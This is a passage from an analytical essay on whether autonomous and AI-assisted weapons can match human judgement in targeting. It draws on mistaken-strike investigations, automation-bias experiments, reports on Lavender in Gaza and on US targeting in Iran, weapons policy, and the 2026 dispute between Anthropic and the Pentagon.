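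The self-preservation argument is weaker than it looks. A robot guarding an outpost protects the soldiers behind it, so their commander would probably set it to fire about as early as a human sentry would. Drone crews provide a partial test, because they face no physical danger. Lewis reports that in Afghanistan drones were more likely to cause civilian casualties than aircraft with pilots on board. This suggests that removing fear achieves little if nobody knows who is on the ground, though it doesn't show that safety makes crews careless, because the two may have flown different missions.

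The governor is similarly limited, because it can block a shot at a civilian only if another part of the system has identified the person as a civilian. Leaving anger out of a machine also does not restrain the people who choose its targets, as the drone sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia showed.

### Heller's critique of the ideal soldier

Heller, writing as a lawyer, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that no such soldier exists.

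Heller argues that if a weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do, its lack of human qualities is no practical objection to it, although a moral objection may remain. He says even most critics accept this. But one definition of the standard that he cites requires a weapon to match "a competent and conscientious human soldier". That is harder than matching the recruit he imagines later, who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die.

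He then argues that the law requires less insight into other people's minds than critics suppose. A soldier may attack an enemy in uniform without asking what that enemy intends. People surrender by giving recognised signs, such as laying down their weapons and raising their hands. A civilian who delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection regardless of motive.

Heller is right about the law here, and his point removes much of Human Rights Watch's argument about reading emotions, but context is still necessary. A civilian carrying a crate towards the front may be carrying ammunition or bread, and the shape of the crate does not show which. Heller's evidence that machines can recognise the outward signs is also weak. He cites one company's system that identifies certain weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty and another's that sorts photographs of consumer goods. Neither example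 comes from combat, and Shaya's radar tests showed that accuracy can fall sharply in unfamiliar scenes.

Heller concedes that people would do better than machines in some cases. Human Rights Watch describes a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are obviously toys, Heller says, machines are well suited to recognising them. If the mother shouts "put your toys down", a machine may understand her language better than a foreign soldier would. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing useful, he agrees that a person could better tell that the children are playing. He also thinks that giving a machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he considered decades away. So he largely accepts premise (3) but denies that it settles the matter.

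His reason is that a soldier who is able to understand such a scene may still fail to. He cites experiments in which:

- very anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calm ones, and shot about one surrendering suspect in five;
- anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent;
- 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants;
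- people holding a gun were more likely to think that someone else was holding one.

These are serious findings, but Heller sometimes overstates them. He says a well-known 2002 study of racial bias in decisions to shoot tested police officers, but its participants were students and other members of the public. When the same research group later tested police officers in Denver, it found much less bias in their decisions to shoot, which suggests that training can help.

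Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than people. The experiments can't establish that because they tested only people, and a tired soldier's high error rate doesn't show how often a machine would err on the same scene. A program trained on past human decisions about whom to suspect could have learned the stereotypes in them.

Another of his examples suggests that people and machines may share some faults. Researchers showed Patriot operators aircraft whose behaviour gave conflicting clues. The operators relied more on a misleading clue if it came early. Salimi found much the same weakness in language models, so replacing an operator with a model of this kind might change very little.

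### What investigations of mistaken strikes found

Evidence from actual operations is messier than laboratory evidence but more relevant. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018) found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent. These figures are shares of the harm done, not error rates, but they show that having a person make the final decision does not guarantee that it is correct.

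In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. The soldiers took the people for men because none of them wore a headscarf. One seemed to have a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls cutting grass for their animals, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

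Somebody who knew how people gather grass in Kunar might have understood what the girls were doing. The soldiers lacked that everyday knowledge. A vehicle or weapon detector would lack it too, and might well have labelled a metal sickle as a rifle. So although the case is good evidence of human error, it is poor evidence that a machine would have done better.

#### Kunduz, 2015

The attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is a much better example for the argument that machines can outperform people at specific targeting tasks. A US gunship killed 42 people there on 3 October 2015 while trying to attack a different building, which the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had moved away to avoid a missile threat, and its sensors then pointed to an open field. The crew chose the nearest large building that fitted the description.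 The sensors later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital.

Shortly before firing, the crew sent its target's coordinates to headquarters. Headquarters had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match. Software is good at comparing two sets of coordinates, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no common sense.

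Heller adds that the military took the hospital's arches as confirmation because a Taliban base nearby had similar ones. Arches are common in the region, so they were no evidence either way. A well-designed program could have supplied that fact if someone had thought to collect data on how common arches were.

#### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces were expecting a suicide attack from a Toyota Corolla, and they had followed a white one driven by an aid worker for about eight hours. Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the matching model was weak evidence that he was the attacker.

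The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Heller says the operators discounted the presence of a nutrition charity and unexpected movements of people in the compound. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes the Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video also played a role. Better cameras would have helped with that, whether a person or a machine was watching. But the operators had far more time than the extra hour a commander might spend watching a bus, and they still didn't change their minds.

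#### A Ranger officer's mistake

Ramos (2026), a former Ranger officer, describes making such an error in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

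Heller could cite this case as a strong example, because an experienced officer with air support, radios and elite troops still got it wrong. Ramos draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that removing people from lethal decisions would be a mistake. He argues that in close ground combat machines compute without judging, and that more data will not fix this.

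His story supports the first half of that view better than the second. A machine that received the same reports would probably have reached the same conclusion, because every report agreed. He needed an independent check on where his own men were. But the story doesn't show that machines can never make such judgements. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

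#### People can improve too

From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. It did more to establish what normal civilian life looked like in an area, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer heavy weapons. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) report in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that these and other changes reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year. CNA found that the changes did not appear to make the missions less effective.

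This complicates Heller's standard. If better procedures can make people safer, a machine that beats soldiers under the old procedures has not beaten the best available alternative. The fair comparison is with a rested crew that has a good camera, a checked no-strike list and time to think. Sometimes no such crew is available, as when an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

### What makes a task bounded

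Some targeting tasks require little wider judgement, and the clearest case is defending a warship against missiles. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, reaches the ship in about 83 seconds. In January 2024 a missile fired by Yemen's Houthis came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automatic Phalanx gun shot it down. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about five seconds.

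No officer could find out anything useful in five seconds, and there is usually little to find out. Phalanx measures how fast an object is moving and whether it is heading for the ship. Lewis similarly observes that a machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but struggle to tell an insurgent without a uniform from a resident who keeps a gun for protection. He recommends certifying a system only for settings where it can make the necessary distinctions.

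The task is manageable when the type of target is military by nature, the area is small, the machine acts for only a short time, and few or no civilians are present. Each of these conditions reduces the information the machine needs. The table compares two fairly bounded tasks with one that isn't.

| | Missile defence on the open sea | Final guidance onto a chosen tank | Searching a road for troop transports |
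|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fast objects heading for the ship | One vehicle already on the screen | Buses and trucks whose status depends on their use |
| Place | A few kilometres around the ship | The last stretch of a flight | Many kilometres of road |
| Duration | Seconds | Seconds | Hours |
| Civilians | Usually none | Depends on where the tank is | Almost certainly present |

Machines still make errors on bounded tasks. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, and hit the American battleship that had released it. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. In each case something friendly had entered the area where the gun treated fast or reflective objects as threats.

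A targeting task is bounded only while certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Those assumptions can stop being true, and somebody has to use judgement to notice when they do. The Vincennes was defending itself at sea, but under a route that airliners used. The Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003 was there to stop missiles, in an area where many friendly aircraft were flying. According to CNA, an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the firing units on without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later.

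### Guiding a drone to a vehicle that someone has chosen

Final guidance is limited in a different way, because a person has just made the difficult decision about what to attack. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its camera feed over a radio link, which jamming or a hill often cuts near the target. With guidance software, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good, and the software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. Wood and colleagues treat this "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that act alone throughout an engagement.

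The software only has to identify which part of the image shows the vehicle the pilot marked, and doesn't need a concept of a tank. The pilot's judgement also has little time to go out of date. At the rate assumed in the refugee-convoy example, the chance of a disqualifying event in the last ten seconds is about 0.03 per cent.

#### Hit rates in Ukraine

In 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds reported for RUSI, a defence institute in London, that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilots' skill and the part of the front. The same year, Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, reported that by his count 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 per cent if he included missions the team called off.

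The researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need nearly seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. However, these figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial of the same missions flown with and without the software, and manufacturers have an interest in high numbers.

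Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that software recognises targets better than pilots do. The software's main advantage is that jamming can't cut it off from the drone. Drones that trail a thin optical fibre also avoid jamming, and they leave a person in control until impact. Camouflage can prevent the software from locking on to a target, as the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk found.

These figures measure success in reaching or hitting a target, not whether the pilot chose a lawful one. If the target is an ambulance, a drone that hits 80 per cent of the time does more harm than one that hits 20 per cent of the time. Heller argues that accurate autonomous weapons will raise fewer problems of proportionality because they cause less incidental damage. That is true when the target is correct, but as Lewis and Ilachinski point out, precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker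 has mistaken for the enemy.

### Software meant to protect civilians

The case for machines is stronger when their job is to find reasons not to fire. CNA has studied more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from two decades of military operations, and CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts them into 12 pathways. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four places to start:

- alert the crew when additional people appear near a target;
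- compare recent images with those that analysts used to estimate civilian harm, and flag changes such as extra parked vehicles;
- warn that the car under observation may not be the one that the crew was following earlier;
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross or red crescent.

These programs only have to direct somebody's attention to what they find, not understand it, and a false alarm usually causes a delay rather than a death. A detector too unreliable to choose targets could therefore still be useful for warnings. In Kabul, an alert about people in the compound might have interrupted the crew's fixation on the car. Lewis and Ilachinski examined an Afghan incident and concluded that several of their proposed tools might have helped, though it is easier to choose the right tools after an investigation has explained what went wrong.

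Such software will also miss some civilians, and a crew used to receiving alerts may treat the absence of one as proof that nobody is there. Some staff reportedly made a similar assumption about Maven before the Minab strike. Armies also have to want these tools, and Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they knew of no military seeking to acquire capabilities for their value in protecting civilians. Some interest has developed since. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says AI could help militaries improve their record, provided people remain accountable.

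The Pentagon claims that its AI assistant cuts validation time by 97 per cent, which would reduce a 100-minute check to three minutes. Staff could use the 97 minutes saved to examine the same target more closely, or to validate 32 more targets at the same depth. The percentage does not show which they would do, and only closer examination clearly helps civilians.

Shoker and Dorsey fear that armies will choose speed. They also ask why, if the tools protect civilians, US forces weren't already using them. The question is fair, though new tools take time to reach the field. To show that this tool improves accuracy, the Pentagon would have to report how many schools, clinics and homes the tool missed or mislabelled, and how many the staff missed without it.

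### More accurate and more harmful

A machine can make fewer errors per target than people and still cause more wrong strikes, because it allows forces to attack more targets. The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of targets multiplied by the error rate. The figures below are illustrative, but the faster pace is close to the number of targets a day that, according to Shoker and Dorsey, US officials credited AI with generating in Iran.

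| | Targets a day | Error rate | Wrong strikes a day | Wrong strikes per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower process | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 50 |
| Faster process | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20 |

This table supports both sides. If an army has a fixed list of 1,000 targets and will attack all of them, the faster process is better for civilians because it causes 20 wrong strikes instead of 50. If the army keeps attacking new targets for 30 days, the faster process causes 600 wrong strikes and the slower one 75. To match the slower process's daily total of wrong strikes, the faster one would need an error rate of 0.25 per cent.

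Which comparison is more realistic depends on what commanders do with the extra capacity. They seem to have used it in Iran, where Shoker and Dorsey say US forces made more strikes in 100 hours than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State, and hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The wars had different aims, so software doesn't explain the whole difference. A defender of the faster pace could also argue that it saves lives by shortening a war. That may sometimes be true, but it is a claim about strategy that the software's error rate can't support.

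#### When every copy has the same fault

The averages also don't show how errors cluster. If each of 1,000 daily strikes had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, nearly every day would bring about 11 to 29 wrong strikes. Copies of one program share the same training and gaps, so they don't fail independently.

Suppose that on 95 days out of 100 conditions are familiar and 1 per cent of strikes are wrong. On the other five days the enemy changes its camouflage, or snow falls, and 21 per cent are wrong. The average is still 2 per cent, but at 1,000 strikes a day that means 10 wrong strikes on a typical day and 210 on a bad one. Tests run only on typical days would give an error rate of 1 per cent, half the true average.

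Shared faults also weaken double-checking. If two checkers are each wrong with probability *e*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong about the same target is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

Two fully independent checkers that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time would both be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong about 2.6 per cent of the time. Two identical copies of a program that receive the same input have a correlation of 1, so the second copy catches none of the first's errors and both are wrong 5 per cent of the time. Using programs from different companies would help only to the extent that they were trained on different data.

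People's errors are correlated too. Everybody following the white Corolla expected a suicide attack, and planners who use the same database will all inherit its mistakes. But analysts differ in background and in what they notice, so they can disagree where two copies of one program would not. According to CNA, imagery analysts watching a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010 reported children, while the drone crew gave the ground force a more threatening picture. The report of children never reached the ground force, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties that the analysts' disagreement with the crew could have prevented.

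One advantage of identical machines is that engineers can repair every copy at once. American forces learned in 2005 how to reduce shootings at checkpoints in Iraq, but CNA found that the lessons did not carry over to Afghanistan, where troops faced the same problem. A software update could have reached machines in both wars on the same day. But someone would have to discover the fault first, and at the bad-day rate in the example above, a two-day delay would mean 420 wrong strikes.

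## Whether human approval supplies the missing judgement

Armed forces mostly rely on the person who approves a strike to notice a program's faults. Usually, a machine estimates what is on the ground and a person decides what to do about it. If that works, premise (3) could be true but hardly matter, because the approver would supply the common sense the software lacks.

### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

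*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) makes the economic case for this division of labour. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction uses the available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a bus is carrying soldiers. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The paper argues that when machine learning makes prediction easier, armies will make more predictions and need more human judgement about what to do with them, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

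A simple model shows how prediction and judgement fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the bus carries soldiers, *B* the benefit of stopping a bus full of soldiers, and *C* the harm of hitting one full of commuters. On average, a strike does more good than harm if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

A commander who thinks that hitting the commuters would be 19 times as bad as letting the soldiers through should require *p* to be above 95 per cent. The machine supplies *p* and the commander supplies the 19. (The law is stricter than this model, since Additional Protocol I tells attackers to presume civilian use in case of doubt.)

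Sometimes a commander can settle the 19 in advance for a whole class of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to automate those decisions, which concentrates power at the top. Where every case is different, people further down have to judge each one. They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
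| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Targeting errors appear where the goal is clear but the data are poor, as with Maven's early trouble with snow. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that war rarely offers both good data and clear goals, so relying more on military AI will make people more important.

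Their grid leaves out time. They say people who work alongside machines must put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing them, but an army in a hurry may not leave time for this.

A bigger difficulty is that judgement in their sense is mostly not common sense. The analyst who noticed that the army's trucks were back from repair changed *p*, not the 19. An approver with excellent values who accepts a *p* of 97 per cent from a detector that is usually wrong will still kill commuters. Goldfarb and Lindsay partly allow for this, saying that machines do not understand when their predictions stop mattering and that people must recognise when the data no longer fit the situation. But that is an extra job for the approver, and it grows with every additional prediction.

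Their argument implies that human judgement becomes more valuable, but greater demand for it doesn't guarantee that an army will have enough.

### What an approver needs

To add common sense, an approver needs information that the machine did not use, time to think about it, and the authority to refuse. Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, and for each one there is an 80 per cent chance that the approver has access to the fact that reveals the error, an 80 per cent chance that the approver has time to use it, and an 80 per cent chance that a refusal would be upheld. If these chances are independent, they multiply, and the approver stops about 51 of the 100 strikes. If the chance of having enough time falls to 10 per cent, the approver stops only about six, and better information can raise that to eight at most.

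*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which human approval works. Software flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A human looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The check succeeds because the video provides information that the flag does not, whereas an approver who saw only a name and a risk score would have had nothing to check the flag against.

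Wood and Rebera also make the stronger claim that people appreciate and respond to situations in ways nobody can write down as rules. They argue that if anyone could, programmers would probably have done so already. This doesn't show that machines can't acquire the ability, because nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face either, and learned systems recognise faces well. Their other argument, that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, is sounder. It applies Fodor's point about evidence to weapons.

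They also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. An officer who thinks hard about the first five targets of a shift may have little judgement left for the fiftieth. An army can use this resource well by sending only the doubtful cases to its best people, but it then needs a way to tell which cases are doubtful.

An officer's authority to refuse depends on how hard it is to refuse in practice, as well as on the regulations. Petrov had to break protocol to act on his doubts about the five missiles. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a written explanation to a general, most officers will learn that their superiors prefer approval.

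### Experiments on automation bias

Even an approver with information, time and authority may simply agree with the machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this tendency, called automation bias, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to say how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

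When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in most cases. The University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, put their accuracy at about 70 per cent before the robot's advice and about 50 per cent afterwards, no better than guessing. The participants were not trained officers and had only a fading memory of the image. It is reasonable for someone in that position to defer to an adviser they believe is competent. The result is a fair warning about approvers who have no independent information, but weaker evidence about those who do.

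In an older experiment on simulated flying, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), all the participants had reliable instruments, and some also had an automated aid that usually gave the right prompts. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people who faced the same events without it. The information was on the panel, but the people with the aid had stopped looking for it. The participants were students, and pilots might do better. Still, officials described something similar at Central Command before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

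Training might help, but a little of it may do harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Describing the adviser as highly competent also affected how people used its advice, whether it was a human or a machine. An army that gives its officers a short, enthusiastic introduction to new software may therefore move them from slight distrust to automation bias. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern could be different for officers.

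None of these experiments tested people who approve real targets. Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the whole arrangement, including the model, its data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. An army could do this fairly cheaply by planting known errors among practice recommendations and counting how many its staff catch in twenty seconds, ten minutes and an hour.

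### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most quoted review time, about 20 seconds per target, comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong about roughly 10 per cent of them. Early in the war, according to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or thoroughly check why the system had chosen someone. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. Common Dreams quotes an officer, "B.", who gave the same figure and said he had "zero added value".

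The original passage describes how long an officer chose to spend, but Shoker and Dorsey write that some soldiers reportedly "had only 20 seconds", which sounds like an imposed limit.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected much of this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

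The two accounts of review could both be true, because the IDF's reply describes what the directives require, without giving review times, and the officers describe what they did. The accounts of what Lavender is contradict each other, and outsiders can't resolve the contradiction. The officers gave specific details anonymously. The IDF, which had an obvious interest in the answer, spoke on the record but in general terms.

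If the officers are right, the check could have caught very little. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, of whom 20 are women. Confirming that each target is male removes those 20 and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 targets, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 8. A male aid worker would pass the check as easily as a fighter. The check also doesn't cover anyone else in the building. The Conversation describes reports of another system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Confirming his sex does not establish whether his children were there, which matters for judging proportionality.

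Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or about 46 days for a hundred analysts working eight hours a day. That would have slowed the campaign considerably, but it was within the means of a large army. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. Of these, only automation bias has much to do with machines. More staff would relieve the tiredness but not the pressure to approve targets.

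### A thousand targets a day in Iran

According to Shoker and Dorsey, the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. The military's public statements support a narrower claim, because neither the count of strikes on the first day nor Admiral Cooper's account of how staff used AI shows that AI proposed all of the thousand.

The figure of 1,000 a day also needs care because it counts targets generated, not targets struck. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If the software really produced 1,000 a day throughout, they struck about a third of them. People may have rejected many of the others, which would be good evidence of real review. It is equally possible that the aircraft were busy, or that the software kept up that pace only briefly.

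A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, rules out human checking only if one person does all of it, though critics sometimes treat such a figure as proof that nobody could have checked. At half an hour per target, the work would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts, which the US military can supply. At the capacity of 5,000 a day that Katrina Manson reported for Maven, it would need more than 300 people who are good at the work. Many fixed targets also enter the files long before a war. The entry for the Minab site was years old, so a lack of time on the day explains only part of that failure.

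Shoker and Dorsey conclude more cautiously that at this tempo the practical capacity to verify targets "risks being overwhelmed". They also cite the monitoring group Airwars, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days. The count shows the scale of the harm but not how much of it better review would have prevented, because strikes on correctly identified targets also kill civilians.

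Knowing how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many targets they refused would show much more. The refusal rate would be the most informative, because an approver who never refuses has either received perfect recommendations or stopped checking them.

### Delay and jamming

People can also die when a reviewer wrongly delays or refuses a request for fire support. On 8 September 2009, fighters ambushed Afghan troops and their American trainers near the Afghan village of Ganjgal. The trainers called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but officers at a headquarters used their authority to delay or refuse it. Five Americans died, one of them later of his wounds, along with several Afghans. A military investigation found that failures of leadership at the headquarters had contributed directly to the deaths.

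Whether another check is worth the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose a mortar is killing one villager every 20 minutes on average, and staff think they have found it. There is a 10 per cent chance that they have the wrong house, in which case the strike would kill eight people. A ten-minute check would catch half of such mistakes. Waiting would allow 0.5 expected deaths from the mortar and prevent 0.4 from a mistaken strike (10 per cent × 8 × one half), so on these numbers they should fire. If the target is a bus that will drive the same route tomorrow, waiting may do almost no harm, so a single review time would not suit both targets.

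The argument from delay is strongest for missile defence, where a person has only seconds and can usually add little. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies a related argument beyond missile defence. It argues that demands for "meaningful human control" assume machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. It proposes starting instead from mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and leaves the rest to subordinates.

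Mission command works with people because a good lieutenant can tell what the colonel would want when the orders no longer fit. That takes common sense, so applying mission command to machines means assuming they have the ability that is in dispute. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. Their approach suits a weapon with a bounded task, where the limits set by the commander leave little for the weapon to judge.

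Jamming raises a different problem, because however much time the approver has, a jammed drone can't receive the answer. If a weapon always aborts when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. But if it may look for new targets instead, the enemy can choose when it operates unsupervised. The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 took a middle course for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, these weapons were not to select any target that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen.

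Jamming is therefore a good reason to let a drone finish attacking a tank that its pilot has marked, but a much weaker reason to let it search for another tank. Soldiers on a front line that civilians left long ago might reasonably disagree, but their argument depends more on the absence of civilians than on the jamming.

### What the rules assume about machines

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Its 2023 version permits autonomous weapons after realistic testing and, in most cases, review by senior officials. The directive therefore relies on testers finding a machine's weaknesses before an enemy does. That is reasonable for a foreseeable condition such as snow, but not for conditions that nobody has thought of. The Pentagon's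 separate, unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 reportedly envisions AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, which would rely even more on machine judgement.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. The treaty would confine other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and limit how long, how widely and how often they can strike. The ban on unpredictable weapons is a response to brittleness, and the restrictions reduce the number of things a machine would need common sense to notice. The ban on targeting people also rests on an ethical objection, so it would still apply to a machine with perfect common sense.

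| | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed | Allowed, within limits |
| A weapon that searches a road for troop buses | Possible after testing and senior review | Barred, because a bus is not military by nature |
| A weapon that selects individual people | Possible after testing and senior review | Barred |
| An officer who approves software's target in 20 seconds | Not covered | Not covered |

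The last row matters most for current practice. Both sets of rules concern autonomous weapons, whereas the armed forces say that people made the decisions in Gaza and Iran. The ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply to an officer who approves a strike, but no rule in the table specifies how much the officer must check for that approval to count as a judgement.

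The draft in the UN talks has the same scope. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's experts have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, still used the older phrase. The new wording does not depend on a fixed assumption about what machines can do, so states can agree to it while disagreeing about how much control a given context requires. This makes it easier to adopt but harder to enforce.

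Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The proposal failed. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so any one can block a decision. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, and activists also blamed the United States.

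Only a two-year mandate survived, under which the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The Red Cross regretted the result and pointed out that 163 states had called in October for negotiations. That much support would be enough for a treaty outside the convention, though probably without the countries building most of the weapons.

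### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits, though its customer may contest them. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven, to drop two restrictions in its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day.

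This is the milder form of premise (3), and it comes from a company that sells the machines. Amodei also wrote that partially autonomous weapons are vital and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Like Scharre and Cummings in 2017, he was describing current systems and left open whether future ones would have the same limits.

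Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, had posted earlier the same day that the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He wrote that it wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The post gave Anthropic until Friday to decide. After Amodei refused, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

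If both sides meant what they said, they hardly disagreed about what machines should do in 2026, only about who should decide. The Pentagon had a serious point, because elected governments normally answer for how their armed forces fight, and it would be strange for a supplier to be able to veto a use in the middle of a war. But "lawful" is a weak limit here, because US law does not ban autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, which is a good reason to listen to its warning, whoever has the final say.

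Shoker and Dorsey argue that the companies' red lines around fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the decision-support systems that the same companies are helping to build. They say governments should have to demonstrate before deployment that those systems can be used lawfully. Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped an officer from approving a target that Claude had helped to find, and neither side's statement dealt with how long the officer should spend on the decision.
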